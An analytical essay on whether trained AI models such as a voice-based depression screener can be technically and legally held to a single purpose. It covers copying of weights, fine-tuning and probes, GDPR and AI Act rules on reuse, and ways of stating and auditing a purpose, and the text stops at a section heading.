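# Can a trained AI model be technically held to the purpose it was built for?

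## What it means to hold a model to a purpose

Purpose limitation is a rule of data protection law that requires an organisation collecting personal data to state what it wants the data for, and to use them only for that purpose or a compatible one. The idea dates back at least to the American Fair Information Practice Principles of 1973, and Article 5 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contains the European Union's version. The rule works well enough for patient files and customer lists, but it is harder to apply to machine learning models. A hospital can train a model on its patient files, delete the files and keep using the model to produce estimates about people who never appeared in them. The hospital may then make a single-purpose commitment, which is a promise that the model will serve only one stated purpose. It is not obvious what, apart from the hospital's good faith,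 could ensure that the promise is kept.

In *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* (2025), the philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff and the legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier imagine a research group at a public university hospital that wants to diagnose psychiatric illness from the sound of a patient's voice. Patients volunteer recordings and anonymised medical records, which the group uses to build a model that can estimate from anybody's speech whether the speaker has depression or an anxiety disorder. An insurance company then obtains the model, runs it on calls to its telephone hotline and uses the results to assess applicants. Applicants have to consent to this, or their applications fail. The volunteers wanted to improve psychiatry, but the model they helped to build is now used against other people with the same illnesses.

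An employer, like an insurer, can reuse the hospital's model. In *Das Risiko der Sekundärnutzung trainierter Modelle*, Mühlhoff (2023) describes a scenario he calls fictional but realistic, in which a software firm that already analyses applicants' voices in online interviews adds the model to estimate each applicant's risk of mental illness. In a later interview with the German news site heise online, *AI models*, he said that the hiring example was "not fictitious". The site reported that an unnamed company offers personnel departments software to recognise depressed applicants by their voice.

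That report is second-hand, and the vendor is unnamed. Among named vendors, Voicesense comes close. Its *Health & Human Resources* page advertises both job-match scores drawn from candidates' interviews and real-time screening for depression, stress and anxiety. Voicesense does not advertise depression screening of applicants, but its chief executive, Yoav Degani, told a trade magazine, in Speech Technology's *Can Voice Analytics Help HR Find Better Candidates?*, that the hiring product analyses candidates' "current state of mind". An applicant has no way to check how separate the company keeps the two services.

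### A model is a file

A real depression screener shows what is handed over in such a transfer. The Californian startup Kintsugi spent seven years developing one, and its former machine-learning team described how it was built in *Voice Biomarkers for Depression and Anxiety* (Abramenko, Stein and Vaz, 2026).

The model takes 30 seconds of speech. A fixed program first turns the sound into a grid of numbers that record how much energy the voice has in each band of pitch from moment to moment. The grid then passes through many layers of multiplication and addition, which produce one score for depression and one for anxiety. The multipliers, called weights, give useless scores before training. In training, a computer runs a recording through the layers, compares the scores with the speaker's answers to a standard questionnaire, shifts the adjustable weights slightly to reduce the error, and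 repeats this with the next recording. Abramenko and colleagues did this with almost 44,000 recordings of 23,743 people. After training, the model consists of the weights and a short program that does the arithmetic, and it runs without the recordings.

The team tested its best model on about 5,000 people whose voices had not been used in training. The model flagged 71% of the people whose questionnaires showed the condition (its sensitivity) and cleared 71% of those whose questionnaires did not (its specificity). The American Psychiatric Association's *Vocal Biomarkers for Mental Health* (2026) judged voice analysis of this kind not yet ready for use in practice, but an insurer or employer may be willing to use it anyway.

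Kintsugi's model was expensive to make but is easy to copy. The company spent $30 million on its work as a whole, while the model's weights are a single 736-megabyte file. A user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, mlipscombe, posted an exact duplicate under the name *dam*. Another user, pat229988, in *DAM TFLite Dynamic-Range Quantized Weights*, compressed the model to about a quarter of its size so that it would run on small devices. On 20 test recordings, the smaller version put every speaker in the same severity class as the original. Neither user needed the training data or a laboratory. Copying also leaves the original unchanged, so a hospital may not notice that its model has leaked, although it would notice that a scanner it had lent out was gone.

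### Fine-tuning and probes

The Kintsugi team also started with an existing model, Whisper, which OpenAI had trained on 680,000 hours of audio to turn speech into text. They trained it further on 688 hours of their own recordings, about a thousandth of the original amount. Training an existing model further on a comparatively small set of new examples is called fine-tuning. The team left Whisper's own weights unchanged and trained only some small add-on modules and a small network on top.

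Nobody built Whisper to detect depression. A latent ability is one that a model has, or nearly has, even though its training objective did not require it, and this one does not seem unique to Whisper. Abramenko and colleagues also tested two models built to verify a speaker's identity. They scored each fine-tuned model by the chance that it would rank a random depressed speaker above a random speaker without depression, where guessing gives 0.5. The two versions of Whisper scored 0.69 and 0.67, and the two identity models scored 0.64 and 0.63. These are weak results from an early stage of the project, but all four are above chance. A model that handles voices well, for whatever purpose, apparently has to capture features of the voice that bear on mood.

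A probe tests what other information a model contains. Between the sound and the final score, the model computes thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations. To test whether the depression screener also contains information about age, a researcher runs recordings of people of known age through the model without changing its weights, saves the activations, and trains a small classifier to predict age from them. If the classifier does well on new speakers, the activations contain information about age, whether or not the model uses it to score depression.

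Near its end, the Kintsugi model reduces each recording to 64 numbers. Two small networks use those numbers, one to score depression and the other to score anxiety. Anyone with the model file could attach a third small network and train it to predict age, or another trait of more interest to an insurer. Such a network, called a probe, can measure what information the numbers contain, but it is also an easy way to put the model to a new use.

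### The same output or a new task

The insurer in the example may want either of two quite different things from the hospital's model, and how likely a technical safeguard is to work depends almost entirely on which one it wants.

The insurer may want the depression score itself. This is same-function reuse, because the model does exactly what the hospital built it to do, but for a different end. Or the insurer may want something the model does not output, such as the speaker's age or a forecast of next year's claims, and fine-tune the model or attach a probe to get it. This is new-function reuse. Reuse is same-function if the insurer needs only the official output of the model as delivered. Feeding the depression score into a bigger risk formula therefore still counts as same-function reuse, even if no employee ever sees the score. If the insurer trains its own claims predictor on the 64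 intermediate numbers, it has given the model a new function.

No change to the weights can prevent same-function reuse and still leave the hospital with a working model. The model is a function *f* that turns a recording *x* into a score *f*(*x*). The doctor uses that score to offer an appointment, and the insurer uses the same score to raise the premium. The weights determine *f*, and the purpose is not one of its inputs, so any change to the weights that makes a recording's score unreliable for the insurer also makes it unreliable for the doctor.

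Because the doctor and the insurer have different recordings, the hospital could try training the model to return nonsense for hotline audio, but an insurer with the model file can filter the sound, or record it differently, until the model returns a real score. The hospital may well want the model to work on telephone audio too. In slides for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Kintsugi described its tool as running in the background of telehealth and care-management calls, "invisible to the patient". What the caller talks about doesn't reveal the setting either. Kintsugi's training speakers talked about things like a favourite holiday or sport, so that the model would work on any speech. A developer could also make the score depend on a secret password fed in with the sound, but this protects the model only as long as whoever guards the password keeps it secret.

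Making the model less accurate would probably hurt the doctor before the insurer, so it doesn't solve the problem. Suppose that 20 of every 100 applicants are depressed and the insurer uses a model with 71% sensitivity and specificity. The model would correctly flag about 14 of the 20 and wrongly flag about 23 of the other 80. A doctor who treated those flags as diagnoses would be wrong more often than right. The flags would still be worth money to the insurer, which sets prices by group, because about 38% of the flagged applicants are depressed, compared with 9% of the rest.

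New-function reuse may be easier to prevent. The hospital doesn't need its model to estimate age, so in principle it can give up that ability and lose nothing, unless the model uses the same features to score depression. Experiments are needed to show whether the ability can be removed in practice and whether it stays removed after fine-tuning. Such abilities can also be hard to foresee. Kintsugi's founder, Grace Chang, told The Verge that her team had tried to strengthen its mental health models with computer-generated speech (Hart, 2026, *It's not easy to get depression-detecting AI through the FDA*). The artificial voices lacked the signals that the model picked up in human ones, and the team found that it could be used to detect faked audio, which nobody had built it to do.

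### What can hold a model, and who has to be held

Three things can hold a model to a purpose: a legal duty on the people who have it, a technical limit in the model itself, and control over who can run it.

A legal duty can cover both kinds of reuse, because a court can ask what the insurer did with the score. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier want a duty that would confine the training, use and transfer of a model to the purposes for which the data was originally collected. Its weakness is that breaches would be hard to detect. As they observe, an insurer could hide the psychiatric estimate inside a larger calculation and never store or display it.

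A technical limit works without an inspector and stays with the model file when it is copied, but for the reasons just given it can only work against new functions. To control who can run the model, the holder usually keeps the weights on its own machines, takes in recordings and sends back scores. The holder can then refuse access to the insurer, but it cannot see what an approved clinic does with a score, and it loses this control once someone else has a copy of the weights.

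Holding a model to its purpose means binding its future owners as well as outsiders. Technical limits and access control are aimed mainly at outsiders, such as thieves and dishonest customers. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier warn that secondary use may come years later, through companies that emerge from a merger or acquisition of the original firm. A buyer acquires the weights, the passwords and the staff together, so no lock on the model will stop it unless the seller has put the key out of reach.

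Kintsugi's models outlived the company. The firm ran out of money while it waited for FDA clearance, and on 11 February 2026, according to AI Directory, it announced that it was closing. In her farewell statement, Chang refused to let the work "disappear into a closed acquisition" and released the models as open weights, which anyone can download. Kintsugi's model card, *Depression–Anxiety Model (DAM)*, lists the intended uses as mental health research, clinical decision support and continuous monitoring. Chang's statement ends with "Please use it well," but the Apache 2.0 licence allows use for any purpose, so the original purpose remains only as a request.

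Hart raised the possibility that employers or insurers would use the released model without the safeguards usual in healthcare, though he reported no instance of it. Chang replied that the organisations with most to gain from abuse "face the highest barriers to actually deploying it", and that underuse was the more realistic risk. She may be right about large insurers, which answer to regulators, but her argument is less reassuring about a small vendor of interview software. Kintsugi gave up control over who runs the model when it released it, and it built no technical limit into the file, so only the law is left to restrict how the model is used. The company did keep its fake-voice detector private, for security reasons.

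The hardest party to bind is the model's holder. A hospital that locks its model usually still has the unlocked version, probably the training data, and certainly the people who know how the lock works. It can sincerely promise to keep the model locked and break that promise five years later, when a new director faces a budget shortfall. A lock restrains the hospital only if the hospital also destroys whatever it would need to remove the lock, or gives it to someone who can refuse to return it.

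## What the law binds, and where it stops at the model

Once the insurer has a copy of the hospital's model, only the law can stop the insurer from using the depression score to set prices. European data protection law covers the volunteers whose recordings were used to train the model and the applicant whose call the insurer runs through it, but it has far fewer rules for the model itself.

### Specified purposes and compatible uses

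Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR contains two duties. The first, purpose specification, requires an organisation to collect personal data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes". The second, compatible use, bars it from later processing the data in ways incompatible with those purposes.

The Article 29 Working Party, a group of national data protection regulators, explained both duties in its *Opinion 03/2013 on purpose limitation*. The opinion interprets an older directive, but the wording is much the same and regulators still cite the opinion. The Working Party wanted organisations to state a purpose precisely enough for others to tell which processing it covers. "Marketing purposes" and "future research" would usually be too vague. The Working Party was less strict about compatible use, since a new purpose can be compatible with the original one, depending on the circumstances.

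Article 6(4) of the GDPR now lists the main circumstances an organisation must consider before reusing data for a new purpose: any link between the old purpose and the new one, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data are, how the reuse could affect the people concerned, and whether there are safeguards such as encryption. Suppose the hospital wanted to give the insurer the voice recordings themselves. Even if the hospital encrypted the files, this reuse would be incompatible with the original purpose. Insurance pricing has no real link with psychiatric research, the volunteers gave their recordings to a hospital they trusted, the data concern their mental health, and they might end up paying higher premiums.

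Few cases are that clear, and the organisation that wants the data applies the test itself. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier call the criteria "somewhat insubstantial and arbitrary". They add that an organisation can skip the test by obtaining consent to the new purpose, and that the original purpose tends to become less clear as data pass through several hands.

### The exception for research

Reusing data for scientific research counts as compatible with any original purpose, as long as the organisation takes suitable safeguards. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators and replaced the Working Party in 2018, has confirmed in guidelines that researchers can skip the compatibility test, according to dig.watch's *EDPB adopts scientific research data guidelines and Europrivacy opinions*. So the hospital could train its voice model on recordings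 it had made while treating patients. Whether the hospital would need a new legal basis is less clear, and the regulators have asked lawmakers for clearer rules on this, according to Inside Privacy's *EU regulators issue opinion on revisions of GDPR and other data laws*.

The exception makes it easier to bring data into a research project but does much less to control what the project produces. The Working Party's main safeguard in 2013 was "functional separation", which means that nobody should use research data to make decisions about the people the data describe. That would stop an insurer from looking up the volunteers, but it would not protect an applicant who never took part in the study.

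Recital 162 of the GDPR, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, goes further for statistics. Under it, nobody should use the result of statistical processing to support decisions about any particular person. If a trained model counted as a statistical result, this would rule out both the insurer's and the doctor's use of it. But a recital guides interpretation and creates no duty of its own, and the hospital would rely on the research exception. The GDPR has no equivalent statement for research.

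Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier would close this gap by requiring that models and anonymised datasets from research be used only for research. Under current law, the hospital gets lighter rules because its work serves the public, and the insurer can later benefit from those rules.

### From the volunteer to the applicant

The hospital's duties are strictest when it collects the recordings. It has to tell the volunteers what the recordings are for, and because health data are a special category under Article 9, it also needs a justification such as their explicit consent.

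Training the model is a further use of the same data, so the stated purpose still applies. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier assume that the hospital anonymises its data, but that is hard with a recognisable voice, and a regulator would probably treat the training run as processing of personal data. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) advises regulators that the developer should be able to explain at this stage what type of model it is building, what the model is expected to do, and any known context of its later use, which could include whether the developer means to sell the model to others. A hospital that wants to commit to a single purpose could therefore record that commitment before training starts, in a document that a regulator may later ask to see.

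The volunteers' purpose limits only the use of their personal data. If the model's weights count as anonymous information, they are not personal data, so the GDPR does not apply when the hospital passes the model on, and the hospital may give it to anyone for any purpose.

The GDPR applies again when the insurer runs the model on an applicant, because both the call and the depression score are personal data. But the relevant purpose is now the insurer's own. If the insurer tells applicants that it records their calls to assess risk, and then uses them to assess risk, it has kept to its stated purpose. Purpose limitation would restrict the insurer only if it ran the model on calls it had recorded for something else, such as staff training.

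Other parts of the GDPR may help the applicant more. Consent to processing health data must be explicit and freely given, and it is doubtful that consent is free when refusing means losing the insurance. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be such a decision if the company receiving the score relies heavily on it. That ruling could apply to a software vendor that sells depression scores to insurers. These protections all depend on somebody discovering that the insurer computes the score.

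### When the weights are themselves personal data

How the law applies at the transfer stage depends on whether the weights are anonymous, and sometimes they aren't. In *Algorithms that Remember* (2018), Michael Veale, Reuben Binns and Lilian Edwards argued that the law can treat some models as personal data. They relied on two kinds of attack from security research. Model inversion reconstructs features of the training data from a model, and membership inference works out whether a particular person's data were in the training set. Where such attacks succeed, a model resembles a pseudonymised file, which contains no names but can be linked to people using other information. The model's owner would then have to handle access and erasure requests, and would need a lawful purpose for storing the model or passing it on.

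Membership inference matters more for the hospital than for most developers. If everyone in the training set was a psychiatric patient, showing that somebody's voice was in it reveals that the person was a patient.

Hamburg's data protection authority took the opposite view of large language models in a 2024 discussion paper. It argued that these models store fragments of words and the relations between them, and that storing such a model therefore does not count as processing personal data, even if the developer trained it on personal data.

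The EDPB wants regulators to decide case by case whether a model is anonymous, and it cites Veale, Binns and Edwards among the research showing that personal data can be extracted from models. Under its test, a model is anonymous only if there is an "insignificant" likelihood that someone could extract personal data about any person in the training data directly from the model, or obtain it by querying the model, whether on purpose or by accident. Regulators have to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

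The result therefore depends partly on who can access the model. The EDPB would accept different levels of testing for a model that only employees can access and one that anyone can download. Kintsugi's released depression screener would face stricter testing, since an unknown number of people can attack the file with unknown methods. Passing a test shows only that the model resists the attacks in that test. If a developer's documents don't convince the regulator that its model is anonymous, the regulator may conclude that the developer has broken its duty to demonstrate compliance.

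A depression screener that outputs two scores has a fair chance of passing. The score it gives a caller describes the caller, and a careful hospital can choose a training method that makes extraction harder. With differential privacy, for example, the developer adds random noise during training so that no single volunteer has much influence on the final weights.

Data protection law can therefore stop holding a model to its purpose precisely because the hospital protected its volunteers well. If the model leaks its training data, the hospital remains bound, because the weights are still personal data. But good protection makes the model anonymous, so the hospital can sell it to the insurer, and that anonymity does not help the insurer's applicants.

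Even when a model's weights are personal data, the law protects the people whose data they contain. The compatibility test covers the possible consequences of the reuse for the volunteers. Harm to the insurer's applicants, who are not in the data, does not fit naturally under any of the test's factors.

The EDPB also considers models that developers trained unlawfully. If personal data remain in the model, a company that acquires it should check where the data came from, including whether they were stolen and whether a court or regulator has found an infringement. If the model is truly anonymous, the unlawful training should not affect the lawfulness of its later use, although regulators can still act against the developer and may order it to erase the model. These checks concern how the model was made, so they pose no obstacle to an insurer that buys a lawfully trained model from a hospital.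 The opinion expressly does not examine whether purposes are compatible under Article 6(4).

Recent court decisions bear on the question but don't answer it. In September 2025 the Court of Justice ruled, in *EDPS v SRB*, that pseudonymised data are not necessarily personal data for everyone who holds them, because their status can depend on whether the holder can identify the people they describe. By the same reasoning a model might be personal data for the hospital, which still has the recordings, and anonymous for the insurer, which doesn't. In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts, but that case was about reusing data for training.

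Two copyright judgments from November 2025 dealt more directly with what a model contains. The High Court in London held that Stability AI's image generator was not an infringing copy of its training pictures, because it did not store them. A week later the Munich Regional Court held that OpenAI's models did contain copies of song lyrics, which they could reproduce almost word for word. Both were first-instance decisions about different models, so they do not flatly contradict each other, and they fit the EDPB's view that the answer varies by model. None of these four cases was about repurposing a lawfully trained model.

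### Intended purpose in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies whether or not a model contains personal data. Much of it is built around a system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The provider is, roughly, whoever develops a system and puts it on the market or into use under its own name.

How strict the rules are depends on the system's intended purpose. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes selecting job applicants and pricing life or health insurance. Providers of such systems must manage risks, keep technical records, make human oversight possible and show that the system meets the Act's requirements. A car insurer's use of the depression score would not fall under the insurance entry.

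Under Article 25, a company that gives a high-risk purpose to a system that was not high-risk becomes its provider and takes on all the provider's duties. If the hospital had released its voice model as a general wellness tool, a health insurer that turned it into a pricing tool would have to meet the requirements as if it had built the system itself. Software that diagnoses illness is usually already high-risk under the EU's rules for medical devices. Changing its purpose in a way the original assessment did not cover counts as a substantial modification, which would also make the insurer the provider.

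The original provider then has to cooperate with the new one and hand over technical information, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. This exception only spares the hospital from helping and still allows the insurer to go ahead, so it only slightly resembles a single-purpose commitment.

Article 25 therefore assigns responsibility for a new use but does not prohibit it. An insurer may use a model built from psychiatric patients' voices to price policies if it completes the risk assessment, the records and the oversight plan. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to track the original purpose for which personal data in the training set were collected, but the system's purpose does not have to match it. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier criticised this gap while the Act was still in draft. They also objected that providers define the intended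 purpose themselves, and argued that a supervisory authority should decide it based on what the system could be used for.

Two other provisions bind users more directly. A company that uses a high-risk system under its own authority must follow the provider's instructions, so a clinic could not use a diagnostic product on job applicants. The Act also bans systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Whether a depression score counts as inferring an emotion is debatable, and a vendor would surely argue that depression is an illness.

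### What the Digital Omnibus would change

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. Parliament gave final approval to the AI Act amendments in June 2026 (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). They took effect in July and postpone some of the Act's obligations. The Commission had proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and insurance until December 2027 at the latest, so an insurer that repurposed the hospital's model today would probably not yet have to carry out the provider's duties.

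The GDPR part is still a proposal. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027 (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). The two sides can negotiate a final text with the Commission only after that.

The most controversial change would state explicitly that companies may process personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of a "legitimate interest", without asking for consent. People would keep a right to object. The privacy campaign group noyb condemned the change in *AI* (2026) as creating "massive loopholes for AI". Companies already use this legal basis for training, and the EDPB accepted in its 2024 opinion that they sometimes may, if the company's interest outweighs those of the people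 affected. The amendment would make that position more secure.

It would not help the hospital much, because the rules for health data are narrower. According to the summary in *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026), the member states' text allows sensitive data in a training set only if they are there incidentally. A company that finds such data must delete them or, where that is technically impossible, keep them out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. A hospital that sets out to collect psychiatric recordings could not use this exception and would still need consent or another justification.

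Two less prominent changes are more directly relevant to purpose. The Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data. According to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the member states rejected this and proposed a separate article on pseudonymised data instead. Such data would not be personal for a recipient who could not identify anyone from it, but would become personal again if the recipient passed it to somebody who could. This follows the reasoning in *EDPS v SRB*, and an insurer might cite it to argue that the hospital's weights are anonymous when the insurer holds them.

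The Commission also proposed the GDPR's first definition of scientific research. The GDPR treats reusing data for research as compatible with the purpose it was collected for, so a wide definition would weaken purpose limitation even if the text of that principle stayed the same. The Commission's definition includes technological development and allows a commercial interest. *What Counts as Scientific Research?* (Wyber, 2026) describes the opposing definitions then proposed by the two members of Parliament in charge of the file. Aura Salla's follows an OECD template for research and development, while Marina Kaljurand's covers only autonomous work in the public interest. Some amendments would confirm that training an AI system can be research, and others would exclude it. If a wide definition were adopted, an insurer might present the development of a claims predictor as research and skip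 the compatibility test for its training data.

The regulators support having a definition, but they want it to require independence, a systematic method and verifiable results. They would also move the mention of commercial interests into the recitals. Science Europe's *Position Statement Digital Omnibus* (November 2026) similarly calls for a definition based on how people do research, whatever its expected application. Such a definition would make it harder for the insurer to qualify. It would not affect the hospital, which would meet almost any definition, or the anonymous model that the hospital may later sell.

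### Attaching the purpose to the model

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier propose a rule that would apply whether or not the weights are personal data. They define it once for models and once for training data:

- **Purpose limitation for models:** anyone may train, use or transfer a model only for the purposes for which the training data was collected.
- **Purpose limitation for training datasets:** anyone who trains a model on a dataset has to prove the purposes for which it was originally collected, and the training and use of the model have to follow those purposes.

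The rule for models would stop the insurer from using the hospital's screener, either directly or as part of its own risk formula. The rule for datasets is meant to stop the insurer from training its own model on the screener's anonymised training data, which the hospital could otherwise share. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier point to UK Biobank, a large collection of volunteers' health data, which had shared anonymised datasets with insurance companies.

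They call the duty to trace where data came from "backward accountability". It falls on whoever trains the model, from the moment they start using the data, even if the data are anonymous and have changed hands several times. The proposal would shift the burden of proof from the volunteers to the insurer. Today the volunteers would have to discover where their data had gone, which they have no practical way of doing. Under the proposal, an insurer that could not show the original purpose of its training data would not be allowed to train on them.

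Before training, the developer would also have to assess how others might reuse the model, including in ways it does not intend. If the assessment found high-risk uses, such as hiring or insurance, the developer would have to register the model and its purpose with an authority that keeps a public database. The hospital would almost certainly have to register its depression screener, since insurance is an obvious use for it.

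A developer who wanted to release a registered model's weights openly would have to wait for the authority's decision. The authority could refuse and order hosted access instead, in which the developer keeps the weights and lets approved users send in data. If this rule had applied to Kintsugi, the company would have needed the authority's approval to publish its models as it closed down. It might also have been unable to offer hosted access, because it might not have had the money to pay for servers.

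The proposal is not entirely clear about how strict it is. Both definitions tie the model to the purposes for which the data was collected. But Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier write elsewhere that people who reuse anonymised data may train only for "compatible purposes", which would bring back the flexible test they criticise in the GDPR. The strict reading allows hardly any reuse without new data, while the looser one would let the insurer's lawyers argue that its purpose is compatible.

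### Arguments against binding the model

The AI Act mostly regulates uses of models rather than the models themselves. One argument for this approach is that a model on a disk harms nobody. The applicant is harmed when an insurer acts on a score, and the harm is the same whether the score came from a hospital's model or one the insurer built.

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier answer that rules on use come too late and are too hard to enforce. An insurer can produce thousands of scores a day. Each applicant loses only a little, few will find out, and those who do rarely go to court. By contrast, a transfer from hospital to insurer happens once and leaves a contract. They also see possessing such a model as a form of power over everyone it could be applied to, and argue that the law should control that power before anyone exercises it.

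The point about enforcement seems right to me as a description of the problem, but it does not make rules on use unnecessary.

An insurer could tell its customers that it will use recordings of their calls to assess risk, then train a depression model on those recordings. This would satisfy both of Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's definitions, and applicants would face the same score. Their rule protects the hospital's work from misuse, but only a rule about insurance pricing can protect applicants from every depression model.

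General-purpose models have no single purpose to be held to. The EDPB says some context is usually clear even early in development, and the French regulator CNIL advises developers of such models to state the type of model and the functions it could feasibly perform. Such a statement gives the regulator something to check, but a list of everything a model can do hardly limits its use.

The training data are a bigger obstacle. Kintsugi built its screener on Whisper, which OpenAI had trained on audio from the internet. The people in those recordings were speaking for many different reasons, presumably none of them to help detect depression. A strict reading of the rule for datasets would have blocked Whisper, and therefore also the hospital that wanted to build a medical tool on it. The proposal works best for a model like the one in Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's example, trained on data that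 people gave for one stated reason.

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier expect the rule to help research, though researchers may worry that it would hold back their work. Volunteers are more likely to give data if they trust that nobody will use the results against them, and other researchers could keep using the model for the same purpose. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier would also register research models only after training, to avoid burdening the project.

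This is a good answer for medical research that stays medical. It works less well for unplanned discoveries such as Kintsugi's fake-voice detector, which is useful and seems to do no harm to the people who supplied the recordings. Under the strict definition, the company would have needed new data, or new permission from thousands of speakers, to use the detector. A compatibility test would probably have allowed it, but would also have given the insurer a chance to argue that its own use was compatible.

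Any version of the rule also depends on how the purpose is worded. In *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (2021), Michèle Finck and Asia Biega argue that purpose limitation can work for data-driven systems, but that broadly worded purposes are one of the obstacles. Organisations have an incentive to choose wording that leaves their options open, and the law gives regulators little guidance on how specific that wording has to be.

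Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier give "medical care" as an example of a stated purpose. That would exclude a firm that screens job applicants, but it might not exclude a health insurer that runs the model on its hotline, offers depressed callers a support programme and keeps the scores. The authority could see in a public register that the hospital had promised to use its model for medical care, but it would still have to work out whether the insurer's programme counted as medical care.

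## Stating the purpose so that it can be tested

If a hospital registers its voice model "for medical care only", it is hard to say what evidence would show that the hospital had broken this promise, since even the insurer's support programme might count as medical care. More precise wording does not necessarily help. Regulators would object if a video service gave its purpose as "improving user experience". But Biega and Finck point out that if the same service wrote that it wanted to "provide personalized video recommendations", regulators would very likely accept this, even if the service changed nothing it does.

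Biega and Finck suggest tying the purpose to a metric. A search company would name the metric it wants to improve, explain how it calculates it, and say whether the improvement must appear on average or for each person whose data it collects. None of these choices is easy, because metrics for the same service often disagree and most are indirect, such as using clicks to measure satisfaction. A hospital that wants to detect depression has less trouble, because that task already has a measurable error rate.

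But the error rate describes only what the model computes. Biega and Finck also propose that two purposes could count as compatible when their measures rise together. A shop that collected ratings to recommend hiking gear might also use them to recommend hiking clothes. The insurer's purpose would probably be compatible with the hospital's under that test, because a more accurate depression score is likely to predict insurance claims better.

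### Purpose as part of a plan

*Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2012) defines an action as being for a purpose if somebody chose it as part of a plan to achieve that purpose. By this definition, purpose depends on the user's aims, which inspecting a model's weights cannot reveal.

The formal version treats the user as a planner. In each situation *s*, the planner chooses an action *a*, which leads to a new situation with some probability. For each purpose *p*, a function *r*ₚ(*s*, *a*) gives the degree to which the action serves that purpose. A planner who cares only about *p* maximizes the expected total of *r*ₚ, with later values counting slightly less than earlier ones, and leaves out any step that adds nothing. An auditor can work out which actions such a planner might take and compare them with a log of what the user did.

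Tschantz and colleagues illustrate this with a hospital doctor who sends a patient's X-ray to a private practice that the doctor also owns. Hospital rules allow this only for treatment. In the example, nine in ten X-rays are clear enough to diagnose immediately, and a second opinion on them adds nothing. If the log shows that the doctor sent a clear X-ray, the auditor has proof of a breach, because sending it only delayed the diagnosis and no plan for treating the patient would include that step. If the X-ray was unclear, sending it was right for the patient, but a doctor who wanted the fee would also have sent it, so the auditor cannot tell which purpose the doctor had.

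The wording of a rule determines what an audit can prove. With an only-for rule, such as "only for treatment", the auditor can prove a breach but can practically never prove compliance, since some other purpose might have led to the same actions. With a not-for rule, such as "not for profit", the auditor can prove compliance if the user's actions make no sense as a way of earning money, but cannot prove a breach if they do make sense that way.

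Tschantz and colleagues also checked whether ordinary people understand purpose this way. They described a case worker who shares a patient's record with a specialist under a rule that allows sharing only for treatment. They analysed answers from 187 people. When the case worker had planned to treat the patient but the treatment failed, 95% said the case worker had obeyed the rule. When the plan was to cut costs and the patient happened to recover, 24% said so. The scenarios mentioned the plans explicitly, which may have nudged people towards judging by them, but the gap is very large.

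Real users often have several aims at once. In *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies*, an earlier version of the work, Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2011) noted that a single plan can contain actions for different purposes, which can make it difficult to tell which purpose each action serves. The insurer's support programme, for example, may both help callers and inform their premiums.

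Software can therefore compare behaviour with a rule, but it cannot determine a purpose from a model or a user account. A clinic login shows that the user works there, but a clinic employee can still pass scores to an insurer. Tschantz and colleagues are somewhat reassured that a user who passes an only-for audit is at least behaving as the rule requires, whatever the motive. But the audit can show this only if the log is complete. If the hospital runs the model on its own server, its log contains the recordings and the scores, but not any later use of those scores to set a premium.

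A better approach is to replace the purpose with conditions that can be checked against records. Tschantz and colleagues did something similar for a regional store of medical records. They simulated when reading a record would help a doctor's future treatment of patients, and suggested that managers could turn the results into a plain rule that doctors may read the record of somebody who is not currently their patient only if they are very likely to see that person. The hospital could likewise require that every recording belong to a patient with an appointment, which a clerk can check against the appointment book without guessing at anyone's motives.

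### What the promise has to specify

Conditions on use deal with same-function reuse. For new-function reuse, the hospital can also claim that the model itself is little help with other tasks. To make that claim testable, the hospital has to specify several details.

The statement of purpose should start with the permitted task and the accuracy the model must keep on it. Otherwise a hospital could meet any restriction by releasing a useless model. The statement also has to say whether the accuracy is an average over all patients or must hold within each age group, because a good average can hide poor results for older patients.

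A testable statement of purpose also names the restricted tasks and describes who might attempt them. *SOPHON* (Deng, Pang and colleagues, 2024), a method for making models resist fine-tuning, assumes a capable opponent who has the weights and examples of the restricted task, may know that the model is protected, and can choose any training method. An insurer fits this description well. It knows its customers' ages and past claims, so it can label its own call recordings at almost no cost.

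The result of a test can depend on the training method. Deng and colleagues adapted an unprotected image model to a new task with ten categories. It reached about 85% accuracy when they retrained all its weights, but about 45% when they replaced the last layer and trained only that layer. The second result was worse than the 63% reached by a model trained from scratch. A tester who tried only the second method would have concluded that the original model gave no head start and needed no lock.

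Even settings within one method affect an attack's result. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) therefore tests its lock over a range of learning rates, which control how far each training step shifts the weights, and reports the attacker's best result. The hospital's promise should likewise cover the best result the reuser can get within a stated computing budget.

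Finally, the promise needs an end date. The hospital can bind itself and its successors to conditions on use for ten years, but it cannot know what training methods people will invent in that time. Any claim about the weights can therefore cover only the methods known when the weights are tested, and the hospital has to repeat the test. If the weights are already public when a later test fails, the hospital cannot recall the copies.

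### Listing what is forbidden or what is allowed

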